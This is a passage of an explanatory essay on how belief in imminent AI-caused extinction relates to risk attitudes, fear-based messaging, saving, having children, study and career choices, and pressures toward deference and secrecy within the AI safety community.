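In the main survey, the researchers randomly assigned each person to questions about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological risks. They asked how severe the risks were, how much risk the person would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action to address the risks. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the paper's list of extreme actions: spending 10% of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

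| People who believed more strongly that... | ...tended to |
|---|---|
| the end is near | see the risks as more severe and support more extreme action |
| humans will cause it | see the risks as more severe and support more extreme action |
| a divine force will cause it | support less extreme action |
| they have some control over it | tolerate more risk and support more extreme action |
| it will be a good thing | tolerate more risk and support more extreme action |

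The first row counts against the idea that people who expect the end soon stop caring about the future. Earlier research had suggested that such people have shorter time horizons and care less about what comes later, according to *Apocalypse now*, UC Irvine's account of the study. The result in the last row puzzled the researchers, since people who would welcome the end have little obvious reason to prevent it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that they checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking could explain the result, and neither did.

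Someone who expects extinction from AI within ten years thinks the end is near, caused by humans and terrible. The first two beliefs went with more support for action. But a secular person who expects AI to kill them soon may have had few close counterparts in the sample, because evangelical Protestants and Muslims scored highly on divine causes and tended to see the end more positively, while nonreligious people thought it less imminent than the religious groups did. People can also mean different things by an apocalypse. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes as mixed, and cites a study of mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal rather than outright destruction.

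End-of-world beliefs were moderately associated with responses to risk. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that these beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. A single measure would need a correlation of about 0.4 to explain that much. Political conservatism explained less than 6% of the variation in end-of-world beliefs. StudyFinds compares that figure with the other two, which is misleading because they measure variation in responses to risk.

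These percentages are for global risks in general. If the five groups were about equal in size, only about 280 people answered questions about technology. In a group that small, an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.09 and 0.31, so the survey could easily miss a modest difference between technology and, for example, the climate. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reports that the examples of technological risk were AI and disinformation, so some respondents may have been thinking about fake news rather than extinction.

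### Why the survey can't settle the question

The researchers randomly assigned which risks people answered questions about, but not what people believed about the end of the world. Cause and effect could therefore run the other way, as they could with p(doom) and poor sleep. A third factor, such as a general sense that society is failing, could also explain the associations. Billet and colleagues found that the associations remained after they adjusted for traits including neuroticism and political conservatism, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

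Across six studies, *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs, attitudes, and behaviors* found that people's general beliefs about the world were correlated with how threatening they thought a pandemic was and whether they intended to protect themselves. But when the researchers tried to change those beliefs experimentally, people's perceptions and intentions stayed the same. Perhaps the beliefs weren't the cause, or perhaps a short exercise is too weak to change how somebody sees the world. A frightening article about AI could have just as little effect, even if people who already believe its claims are unusually willing to act.

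Supporting an action is also different from taking one. Respondents can easily agree that the government should spend 10% of GDP on a problem, or favour martial law, while doing nothing about AI themselves. More support is not necessarily good either, because two of the three extreme actions could themselves do harm.

In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a news release about the study, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change, but in his survey, people who thought the end was near supported more action. Both could be true if the young people he has in mind feel they have little control. Witte's model predicts that expecting the end soon will increase support for action much more among people who feel they have some control than among those who feel they have none. Finding that nearness and control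 are each separately associated with support doesn't test that prediction.

### Experiments with frightening messages

Experiments with health and climate messages can separate cause from correlation, but they don't test long-held beliefs. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 papers with about 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. An effect of that size would put about 61% of recipients above the comparison group's average.

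Frightening messages worked better when they told people that they could do something effective, as Witte would expect. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear backfired, and messages without that reassurance still had a positive effect on average. Feeling little control may therefore weaken the motivating effect of fear more often than it reverses it. Messages also worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as a screening test, than when they recommended something people must keep doing. This is less encouraging for AI safety, where useful work often takes years.

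Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested how short climate interventions affected an easy action, sharing climate information on social media, and a more demanding one, doing a tedious screen task to have trees planted. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group. One intervention, which used gloomy information about climate change to provoke negative emotions, increased people's willingness to share by about 12%, more than any other. None of the 11 interventions increased the amount of work people did on the screen task, and several reduced it.

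People may have done less of the task because they felt despair, or because they were bored and might have had less patience left after completing an intervention. Either way, people's willingness to pass on a warning is poor evidence that they will work on the problem. Similarly, a frightening estimate of the risk from AI could spread quickly online but lead few people to spend years on research.

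Neither project varied the probability of extinction. Researchers could test its effect directly for AI by telling randomly chosen groups that experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 10% or 50%. Half of each group would also read about a policy that could plausibly reduce the danger. Everyone could then choose whether to make a sacrifice, such as donating part of their payment for taking part. On Witte's model, donations should rise with the stated probability among people who had read about the policy, and level off or fall among those who hadn't.

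### Two responses to very high estimates

Some people who think extinction is extremely likely have written about how they keep going. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk nonprofit, proposed that humanity aim for "death with dignity". He wrote that survival was out of reach, and that people who found this demotivating should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

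Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival (the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction), so each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, though the first is a gain of 0.1 percentage points and the second a gain of nearly 17. A donor choosing between them should pick the second, so dignity is a poor guide to where money does most good. But it gives people who think the odds are terrible a goal they can reach. Ruby's *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan they feel has less than a 70% chance of success. People who expect humanity to die may still feel at least 70% sure of adding a little dignity.

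In his "Death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky rejected calmly accepting extinction, although the title sounds resigned, and wrote that fighting for longer earns more dignity. He warned against desperate schemes that only make sense if one assumes they will work, and against lying to keep people hopeful. A colleague explained, with his approval, that the post's title and final answer were April Fool's jokes, that the rest was sincere, and that MIRI hadn't given up.

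Yudkowsky did, however, say that he was trying a little less hard than before. He had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed closer to 50%. The mathematical reason is that a small improvement in the log odds of survival raises the probability of survival, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.05 when *p* is 5%, so the same improvement does about five times as much good at 50%. A person with limited energy might sensibly save some for when the odds are more even.

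The reply *Success without dignity* disputes the starting point, arguing that the future could still go many different ways and that extra effort is most valuable in that situation. If so, people who think extinction is moderately likely have more reason to work hard than people who are nearly certain of it. Convincing somebody that the risk is 95% rather than 50% could then make them think less effort is worthwhile, even if it frightens them more.

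Ruby's guide is more about living with the belief. He suggests a 3% or 5% chance that superintelligent AI goes well, and compares the situation to having a terminally ill loved one, except that everyone has the illness. Like Greenberg and Jo, he recommends acceptance without giving up. He says readers should pursue whatever is valuable, both by enjoying life now and by working for a future so large that even a small chance of it is worth a great deal. He describes his own work as "creating space for miracles", meaning that it probably won't help but could leave people better able to use unexpected luck. He doesn't think a good person would retire to the countryside.

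He also tells readers not to distract themselves from the danger or adjust their estimates to feel better. He is asking them to resist a strong temptation, since Witte expects frightened people with little control to cope through avoidance and denial. He admits that he will probably look at the danger too much and that it will hurt him a bit. He also thinks that expecting doom can cause depression, which makes every prediction gloomier. A person's conclusion that nothing can be done may therefore reflect their depression as much as the actual situation.

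Neither Yudkowsky nor Ruby advises people to stop trying, though Ruby also thinks it makes less sense to sacrifice the present when the odds are worst. Their advice is less helpful on Witte's first question, whether anything would work. One reader complained that Yudkowsky left some people feeling abandoned by dismissing most other approaches to AI safety without offering an alternative. MIRI (2024) later gave a partial answer in its newsletter. It had become more pessimistic about researchers solving the technical problem in time, but more hopeful about international agreements to halt the development of the most advanced AI, so it made public communication and policy its top priority. But people who give up are much less likely to publish guides or newsletters about it, so these examples can't show how many people stop trying because of a very high p(doom).

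## Careers, study, savings and children

Many large decisions involve giving something up now for a benefit decades later. A worker who pays into a pension has less to spend at 30 and more at 70, and a medical student goes through years of exams for the sake of a long career. Someone who doubts that those later years will come has less reason to do either, and more reason to take a holiday or start urgent work straight away. Changing their plans may be sensible if they are right about the risk, but if they have overestimated it, they may still be worse off in old age as a result.

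### The arithmetic of a pension

Suppose savings earn 4% a year after inflation, so a dollar saved today grows to about $2.19 in 20 years. Money is useless after extinction, so a saver who puts the chance of extinction within those 20 years at 20% should expect the dollar to be worth about $1.75 on average, which is still a good reason to save. A saver who puts the chance at 80% should expect only about $0.44, and so loses on average by saving. The break-even point is a 54% chance of extinction within 20 years, far above the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey.

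Even the second saver may want to save something, because an extra dollar matters more to a pensioner with nothing than to a well-paid 35-year-old. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who already spends twice as much. On that assumption, and ignoring ordinary impatience, the second saver should still plan to spend 44 cents in 20 years' time for every dollar they spend now. They can stop saving if a state pension would provide that much, but if they would otherwise have no income then, stopping completely is a mistake even by their own estimate.

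Someone who over-estimates the risk, and so spends $10,000 a year for ten years instead of saving it at the end of each year, will be about $263,000 poorer in today's money 20 years after the last missed payment. Losing an employer's contributions would make the loss larger, though they did get to enjoy the $100,000 they spent. Someone who makes the opposite error, saving the same amount and then dying along with everyone else, has gone without $100,000 of spending but doesn't have to live with the result for decades.

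A lack of retirement savings is poor evidence that someone expects AI to kill them, because people can also stop saving when they expect AI to make them rich. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider two extreme outcomes: AI that exterminates humanity, and AI that does what people want and makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, an economy becomes nearly 14 times as large in a decade. If everyone shared in that growth, a few thousand dollars saved in 2026 would hardly matter in 2036, so people who expect either outcome would have reason to spend now. According to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, Elon Musk has suggested that saving for retirement will become irrelevant because AI will make people rich.

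A third possible outcome is a reason to save more. AI might take most people's jobs while the new wealth goes to whoever owns the companies, and then people with savings would be much better off than people who relied on wages. Someone who thinks extinction and mass unemployment each have a 30% chance might sensibly save more than they would have without AI.

### Did fear of nuclear war reduce saving?

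Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, applied similar reasoning to the Cold War, arguing that people who see a greater threat of catastrophe expect a shorter future and become less willing to put off spending. He tested this by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of saving in the United States. Such a test is hard to interpret because a country has only one saving rate each year, and inflation, taxes and pensions were changing over the same decades.

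Surveys of individuals partly avoid that difficulty, because people who answer in the same month face the same economy. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving rather than drawing down their savings. People who feared it more also had less favourable changes in how much they saved, and planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. These links held after adjusting for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics, and Russett and Slemrod describe them as broadly consistent with other comparisons over time and between countries.

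(In reviewing this research, Chow and colleagues write that fear of nuclear war went with higher saving. This looks like a slip, since Russett and Slemrod report the opposite and the review offers the finding in support of a theory that predicts lower saving.)

The surveys support the theory only weakly. Chow and colleagues report a sample of 431 Americans, and gloomy people may both fear war and neglect their finances for reasons that the adjustment missed. Nuclear war also differs from extinction because some people would probably survive it. Their savings might disappear along with the banks, so a person could expect to live and still see no point in saving.

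Studies of people's own life expectancy provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. Chow and colleagues describe one from Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment reached some places earlier than others. People saved more and spent more on education where the treatment had raised life expectancy. In an experiment, also in Malawi, researchers gave people accurate information to correct overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, which led them to invest more in farming and livestock. This experiment is especially relevant because it changed only what people believed, not how long they were likely to live.

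People respond in the same way when the news is bad. Huntington's disease is an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around 60 years. Chow and colleagues report that carriers who learned earlier that they had the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. That is a very large effect, given that most carriers live for several decades after graduation. But a genetic test is close to conclusive, while someone who expects extinction from AI can easily find a well-qualified expert who disagrees. They may therefore hold the belief less firmly, or not firmly enough to act on it, as with the people who told a pollster in 2012 that the world would end that December.

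If many investors expected either extinction or extremely fast growth, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings. Chow and colleagues therefore propose watching long-term, inflation-adjusted interest rates for signs of either expectation. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quotes a study of US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, which found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. So investors as a group don't seem to have reacted to new models by expecting either outcome. This is weak evidence about how individual believers save, because they own such a small share of the world's bonds that they could all spend their savings without moving the market.

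### People who changed their plans

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, by Wong (2025) in The Atlantic, reported that Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, does not pay into a pension. An essay by Tobes (2024), *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, took its title from the same kind of choice. A reader who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay regretted every payment they had made into their own pension. They had been very uncertain until that week, and the main thing that changed their mind was Gemini 1.5, a Google model. That is a lot of weight to put on one product release, because a pension runs for 40 years and companies have announced better models many times since.

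People who expect human-level AI soon have also drawn different conclusions about saving. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant in their twenties worried less about retirement savings, and another saw no point in planning for retirement at all. A third still meant to build up savings, because going without them would make them anxious. A young doctor in India thought he would more likely than not be dead by his forties, but kept saving in case AI arrived slowly and took people's jobs first. He reasoned that money would make no difference if AI killed everyone or solved everything, so he might as well prepare for a future in which money still mattered.

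Some people in the discussion seem better off for expecting less time. One had made large sacrifices in the hope of retiring early, and now spends more. Others asked out people they liked, got back together with a former partner, gave more to charity or planned a long-postponed trip to Thailand. Someone who saves too much or puts off everything enjoyable can benefit from changes like these, even if the belief behind them is wrong. But this can go too far. The person planning the trip had stopped caring about the risk of dying from Covid or in a car. They had also decided that long-term health wasn't worth much effort, although they found that too much unhealthy food made them feel bad straight away.

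People who hold the belief differ even in the pleasures they choose. Two participants expected AI to write better than people soon. One started writing short stories while human fiction might still be worth reading, and the other, the Indian doctor, decided writing a novel would be a waste of time.

The discussion can't show how often belief in extinction leads people to stop saving. The nearest survey evidence is about the fear of losing a job to AI. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* analyses two waves of a national survey of about 1,300 heads of household, from December 2024 and December 2025. Between the two waves, the share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the following year rose from 11% to 21%. After adjustment for income, age and other characteristics, workers who worried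 about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller part.

People who fear losing their income usually have a reason to save more while they can, but the Boston Fed suggests that some of the worried workers may already have been short of money or expecting to be. Of those who could afford less in 2025 than a year earlier, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of the others. Unless future surveys about extinction also include questions about jobs and household finances, researchers could mistake the effects of money problems for the effects of fearing extinction.

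A Business Insider poll is closer to the subject but much less reliable. Briefly reports that about 200 newsletter readers volunteered answers on whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving, and 6% said they weren't worried about retirement and would let AI take care of the future. The readers were responding to Musk's promise of abundance, so even the 6% were expressing trust in AI rather than an expectation of extinction.

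### Having children

Ignoring every other danger, a child born today would have about an 82% chance of reaching 18 if the yearly risk of extinction is 1.1%, and about a 23% chance if it is 7.7%. A prospective parent who believes the second figure has to decide whether a life that will probably be short is worth starting. The doctor in India decided that it is. He fully intends to marry and have children, though he thinks they probably won't outlive childhood, because he would rather have lived to five than not at all. Other people could accept his estimate and think it cruel to have a child.

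A shorter future weakens the case for having children less than the case for saving, because much of what parents value happens in the first ten years, while a pension is a more distant reward. Children can also be a reason to work on AI safety. One parent in the LessWrong discussion had started looking for a way to contribute because they expected AI to kill their children or grandchildren.

Mistakes about children are harder to repair than mistakes about money. Someone who stops saving at 30 and changes their mind at 40 can make up part of the difference by saving more, but a woman who decides against children at 32 and changes her mind at 42 may no longer be able to conceive. Waiting a few years as a compromise, to see what AI does, can therefore become a permanent decision. Someone who has a child despite serious misgivings can't undo that either, and the child bears the consequences.

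### Whether to study first

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and left before finishing her degree. Drawing on a Forbes article, Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that Blair was concerned she might not live to graduate and thought a large majority of scenarios would end in human extinction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people.) She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to return to MIT.

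The risk of dying before graduation rarely justifies leaving. A student with two years to go who thinks there is an 80% chance of extinction within nine years has, by that estimate, about a 70% chance of living to graduate. If the estimate is 20% within 20 years, the chance is about 98%. The argument for leaving has to be about what else the student could do with those two years. Blair, for example, found a job in the field she cares about.

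Nikola Jurković, who was active in Harvard's AI safety club, made the case for leaving college without mentioning extinction. He told Forbes that AGI was perhaps four years away and the automation of the whole economy perhaps five or six. If AI will end a person's career within a few years, he argued, each year at college uses up part of a short working life. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely. Jurković's argument depends entirely on how soon AGI arrives, so a student could accept it and leave college while thinking extinction almost impossible. A student who sees a 50% chance of extinction in the 2060s would have no reason to leave early.

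People who want to reduce the risk face a similar choice between starting work on it now and building skills first. Suppose someone has 40 years left before retirement and could spend the first five training. The table shows how much more productive the training must make them for both plans to produce the same expected amount of work before any catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Productivity needed after five years of training |
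|---|---|
| None | 1.14 times |
| 20% within 20 years | 1.18 times |
| 80% within 20 years | 1.53 times |
| 80% within nine years | 2.45 times |

The first two rows are almost identical, so a moderate risk spread over decades is no reason to skip training. In the last row, training has to be exceptionally useful to be worthwhile. The table also gives a year of work in 2060 the same value as a year in 2027. Someone who expects human-level AI in four years, and thinks whether humanity survives will be decided then, has no reason to start a five-year course in order to help, however good the course is.

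The calculation only applies to people who could do useful work now. An 18-year-old with no technical knowledge may have nothing to contribute to a research team, and so would lose very little by training first, even on short timelines. People also learn on the job, which makes the choice between work and training less stark. The type of training matters too. The Indian doctor ruled out specialisms that would take more than ten years, but he didn't give up medicine.

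### Does fear bring the right people into AI safety?

Fear gives people a reason to work on AI safety without making them good at it. Someone who believes they have nine years to live may leave a job they do well for AI safety research, and may not consider whether they have any aptitude for it. Fellowships and other short programmes turn many of these people away. Those who get in may burn out, as many people in Greenberg's survey had.

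The argument on the other side is that the problem needs more people than ordinary career incentives will supply. A talented physicist could have a comfortable career without thinking about AI. One physicist in the LessWrong discussion was moving from particle physics to research on making AI systems' aims match human values, partly for altruistic reasons and partly because they didn't want themselves and their friends to die. If the risk is anywhere near as high as they think, fear has helped move somebody with strong mathematical training to a more important problem. The field also employs people who aren't researchers, such as Blair.

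Not everyone who fears AI goes to work on the problem. The Indian doctor thought he lacked the mathematics and that his donations would be trivial beside the billions already going to the cause, so he spread the word online instead. The former enthusiast for early retirement regretted not being an expert but doubted that he would have succeeded, and he bought advertisements for podcasts about AI risk. Both may have judged their abilities correctly, but imposter syndrome is common in the field, so they may have underrated how useful they would have been.

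A fellowship's acceptance rate can't show which effect is larger. If a programme rejects 95% of applicants, the field might be crowded with unsuitable people, or it might have far more good candidates than places. The later careers of those who got in are also hard to interpret, because a selective programme picks people who would probably have done well anyway. Comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out would be more informative. Such a study would also need to record what both groups gave up to apply, because a rejected applicant who abandoned a degree has lost much more than one who spent an evening on a form.

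Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the education company Coursera, claims that talk of extinction deters young people from entering AI. It is plausible that some students don't want to help build something that might kill everyone. Whether this is a harm depends on what they would have done in the field. Losing a student who would have improved cancer screening is clearly a harm, but people who think AI companies are moving too fast may be glad if those companies find it harder to hire. The talk could also deter students who would have made AI safer.

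To support the claim, one would need to know how many students turned away from AI, and why. Individual students can give extinction as their reason, but a fall in applications could have other causes, such as fear of unemployment. In June 2026, 73% of American adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). A teenager who hears that AI now writes much of the world's software might avoid a computing degree without thinking about extinction at all. One would also need to count the people whom the same warnings drew towards the subject, as they did Blair and the physicist.

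### Planning for a short future and a long one

In "Practical Advice for the Worried", the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz looks for plans that make sense whether or not AI soon causes human extinction. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer science professor who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues in "You will be OK", a post for young readers of LessWrong, that people should set aside any probability of doom they can't control and concentrate on the outcomes in which their choices matter. He points out that Americans and Russians grew up with a real chance of nuclear war and got on with their lives. He accepts sensible precautions against dangers people can influence, such as wearing a seatbelt, but thinks they should then put the danger out of their minds.

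Barak's rule is hard to fault as advice about worrying, and it agrees with much of what Greenberg told anxious people, but it works less well for financial planning. Money saved for age 70 is useless if the world ends when the saver is 50, while money spent at 35 will already have been enjoyed. People deciding how much to save therefore need to consider the chance of extinction, even if they can't influence it. If there is a 20% chance of extinction within 20 years, ignoring it means valuing a saved dollar at $2.19 when it is worth $1.75 on average, which is a tolerable error. If the chance is 80%, the same dollar is worth only 44 cents on average. Barak limits his rule to probabilities that aren't close to 100%, but it leads to poor financial decisions at probabilities well below that.

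The rule does work for choices that matter only if humanity survives for a long time, such as which pension fund to pick.

Many of the replies objected to the title. On 1 January 2026 Barak added that he wasn't promising anything. He meant partly that the most likely outcome is a vast improvement in most people's lives, and partly that people should live from day to day as though they will be OK. One reader replied that being the most likely outcome isn't enough, since most smokers don't die of lung cancer but people still quit to avoid it, and parents protect their children from risks far below 1%. Barak answered that he had already made an exception for risks people can reduce, and the reader acknowledged missing it.

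A more serious complaint was that Barak had misunderstood what young people are afraid of. Several replies were about work. One person who regularly advises students said they could only tell students that things were changing too fast to know, and that they wouldn't go into entry-level software themselves. An employee of MIRI argued that the uncertainty is the problem. Someone who knows they will graduate into a bad economy can lower their expectations and plan around it, but someone who can't rule out either slow change or the automation of everything has to prepare for both, and most people can't afford to. The employee also resented being reassured by someone who earns a great deal at an AI company. Barak conceded that he had addressed only part of what people worry about, and perhaps not the most important part.

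He is financially comfortable, so he could follow his own advice at little risk to himself whichever future arrives, though that doesn't make him wrong. He also expects AI to turn out either well for nearly everyone or badly for nearly everyone, which would leave individuals little to hedge against. His critics expect some people to do well while others lose their livelihoods, and in that case savings and qualifications are worth more than his argument implies.

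A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested another rule, that anybody with very broad timelines, say from 10 to 200 years, should do nothing unusual until they see strong evidence that AI is five or ten years away, and only then switch from long-term saving to enjoying the money. The advantage is that a saver can stop later, whereas a person who has spent everything can't go back. But it is unclear what counts as strong evidence. When asked, the participant had no great indicators to offer, and the reader who regretted their pension thought that Gemini 1.5 was evidence enough. Many pensions also lock money away until a fixed age, so a person who follows the rule needs to keep some savings in an ordinary account, and may lose tax relief as a result.

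Someone who gives equal weight to the 20% and 80% estimates should put the chance of surviving the next 20 years at 50%. A saved dollar is then worth about $1.10 on average, so they have a slight reason to keep saving, and a stronger one if they would otherwise be poor in old age. For the same person, five years of training is worthwhile if it makes them at least 26% more productive. They could finish a degree that is nearly complete, apply for jobs in AI safety before resigning from their current one, and take the trip to Thailand this year. None of this will satisfy someone who is sure the world will end by 2030, for whom almost any saving is a waste. Planning for both outcomes is also much easier for a programmer with money left over each month than for a 22-year-old who has to choose between a pension payment and the rent.

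## Pressure, dissent and extremism in groups that share the belief

Colleagues often influence people's decisions about work and money. In a workplace where nobody pays into a pension, like the one in the title of Tobes's essay, a new employee may feel odd being the only one who does. Colleagues can also influence the belief itself. In a group that expects catastrophe soon, members may defer to a few respected estimates, and people who doubt those estimates may leave. Members may gain status by overworking, and ordinary rules may seem less binding. All of this happens in groups unrelated to AI. The evidence that it happens in the AI safety community comes mostly from a few insiders, and other insiders dispute some of it.

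### Deference and departing doubters

A newcomer can't check every argument about AI risk, so giving weight to someone who has studied the subject for years is sensible. But if a hundred people do this, they are wrong to treat their agreement as a hundred separate opinions. If everyone is equally reliable and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates is only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, which is about two for 100 people and a correlation of 0.5.

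Anna Salamon (2020), in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, describes a more personal kind of deference. Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning in workshops. Over 12 years, she had talked to a few hundred people who were starting to take seriously the idea that AI could transform the world. Some of them concluded that because AI risk was so important, they should pick somebody at MIRI or a similar organisation and assume that this person knew more than they did about their own careers. But high stakes are a reason to choose an adviser carefully, and an expert on AI may not know what a particular 22-year-old is good at.

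Colleagues can also demand deference. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, doubted that human-level AI would arrive soon. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalls someone in the community telling her that she must therefore think she was better than Eliezer Yudkowsky at judging whose reasoning to trust. (She later added that Yudkowsky himself would reject this way of settling an argument.)

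Taylor thinks the pressure grew when people began to expect human-level AI sooner. In early 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that it was 5 to 15 years away, and the leaders of MIRI and CFAR also shortened their estimates. MIRI then became very secretive. Taylor says she and other researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, saying that open discussion would make it arrive sooner.

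This part of her account is the most useful because it connects a change in the belief to a specific rule that made dissent harder. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Secrecy makes it hard for a researcher who thinks the timelines are wrong to say so or to find out which colleagues agree, though it may be justified if publishing would speed up a dangerous technology.

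Other parts of the account are more doubtful. Taylor was responding to a former member's description of psychological harm at Leverage Research, an organisation in the same social circles. She claimed that most of what was bad there had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. A colleague whose time at MIRI overlapped almost exactly with hers thought the two situations were very different, but agreed that it was a good time to examine the safety of organisations in the field. Another colleague believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. When somebody else wrote that CFAR's staff had cut themselves off and looked down on outsiders, a person who had worked there replied that their own friendships outside the community had grown stronger.

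Taylor also linked a psychotic episode she had in 2017 to this environment. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that she had left out the influence of an associate who he thought had caused her mental health problems. According to Taylor's follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, her post's score on LessWrong then fell from more than 200 to 61, while his comment reached 382. Many readers seem to have found him persuasive, but the votes are not evidence that he was right. The cause of her illness has little bearing on whether MIRI told its researchers not to discuss their work.

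If doubters respond to such pressure by leaving, a group can become more extreme without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 40 members put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 40 put it at 20% and 20 put it at 70%. The average is 24%. If 30 of the 40 least worried members leave, the average rises to 32%, and high estimates look more normal to newcomers. Yudkowsky described this process in a 2007 essay, "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", so the community has long known about it.

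Knowing about it doesn't prevent it, but there is little evidence of how often it happens. Taylor is only one doubter who left, and people leave research jobs for many reasons. AI companies may instead lose their most worried staff. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he was so worried, and Jeffrey Ladish left the company in 2022 to study how AI can evade human control, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Departures like these would leave the remaining staff less worried on average.

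An organisation could test for this by recording people's p(doom) when they join, then comparing the estimates of those who leave and those who stay. Similar estimates in the two groups would count against the idea. It could also test for deference by asking people for their timelines before and after a well-known forecaster changes theirs. If people changed their timelines too, even though the forecaster gave no new argument, they were probably deferring.

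### Overwork and ordinary rules

Salamon compares coming to believe in transformative AI with losing a childhood religion. A person who stops believing in God may briefly be unsure whether it is worth getting up in the morning, because their reasons for getting up had involved God. People who had just accepted the arguments about AI sometimes wondered whether they should ever buy hot cocoa again, now that they had something important to do with the money. One of them went to the beach with friends because it was on a to-do list for avoiding burnout, and couldn't work out how to enjoy it.

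A person can have these private worries without any encouragement from colleagues. The evidence that overwork earns status is thinner. Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Salamon that he had met many people who thought such an outlook was right and blamed those who didn't share it. Greenberg's survey found that trouble switching off from work was common, but couldn't show whether anyone admired people for it. The beachgoer's plan suggests that the community also values avoiding burnout, at least officially. The status explanation would be weaker if people who keep to a 40-hour week were promoted and respected as much as equally productive colleagues who work longer.

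High stakes can make breaking moral rules seem justified. With about 8 billion people alive, an action that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and a lie to a donor seems trivial by comparison. Salamon heard people reason this way, asking whether expedience mattered more than honesty. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, reports seeing much worse in the community over the years: deceit about what projects were for, and contempt for outsiders, whom some people called "NPCs" after the background characters in video games. He says he behaved badly too. But he describes no particular cases, so readers can't check how serious or common this behavior was.

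The calculation is weak because nobody can measure an effect of one in a million, or even tell whether it is positive. A lie that is discovered may damage trust in every other warning about AI. Salamon thinks that many of the reasons for honesty apply more strongly when the stakes are high. She also recommends teaching newcomers about the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any member of a group can act without the others' agreement. If an action would be harmful, and each of 20 people independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly thinking it would help, there is a 64% chance that at least one will want to go ahead.

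She thought CFAR had contributed to some people's loss of ordinary caution. In her account, people arrive with habits that protect them from nonsense, such as dismissing claims that sound absurd or saying they don't know when they lack good evidence, but these habits also stop them from thinking about AI risk. CFAR's workshops and Yudkowsky's writings sometimes weakened the habits, which made it easier for people to accept ideas that were strange but true, as well as false ones. She guessed that this kind of effect was large enough to matter strategically but not overwhelming.

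Two people who recognised themselves in Salamon's essay disagreed with parts of it. Kaj Sotala thought he had been vulnerable because he already felt guilty and worthless, and that people with such feelings may be especially attracted to a demanding set of ideas. His explanation is a selection effect. For a period at university, Ben Pace found most people dull and opened meetings with friends by listing 10 to 15 topics in order of usefulness. He regarded this as a passing phase and thought the ideas had made him happier and given him stronger friendships. His experience suggests that a study of newcomers alone would exaggerate the lasting harm. Salamon's sample also consists of people who chose to talk to her, many of them presumably through CFAR.

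### Arguing in public

The AI safety community publishes a lot of disagreement for a group under pressure to agree. Salamon's essay criticised an organisation she helped to run, and LessWrong's editors promoted it. Estimates of the risk also vary widely. For example, *Success without dignity* is more hopeful than Ruby's guide.

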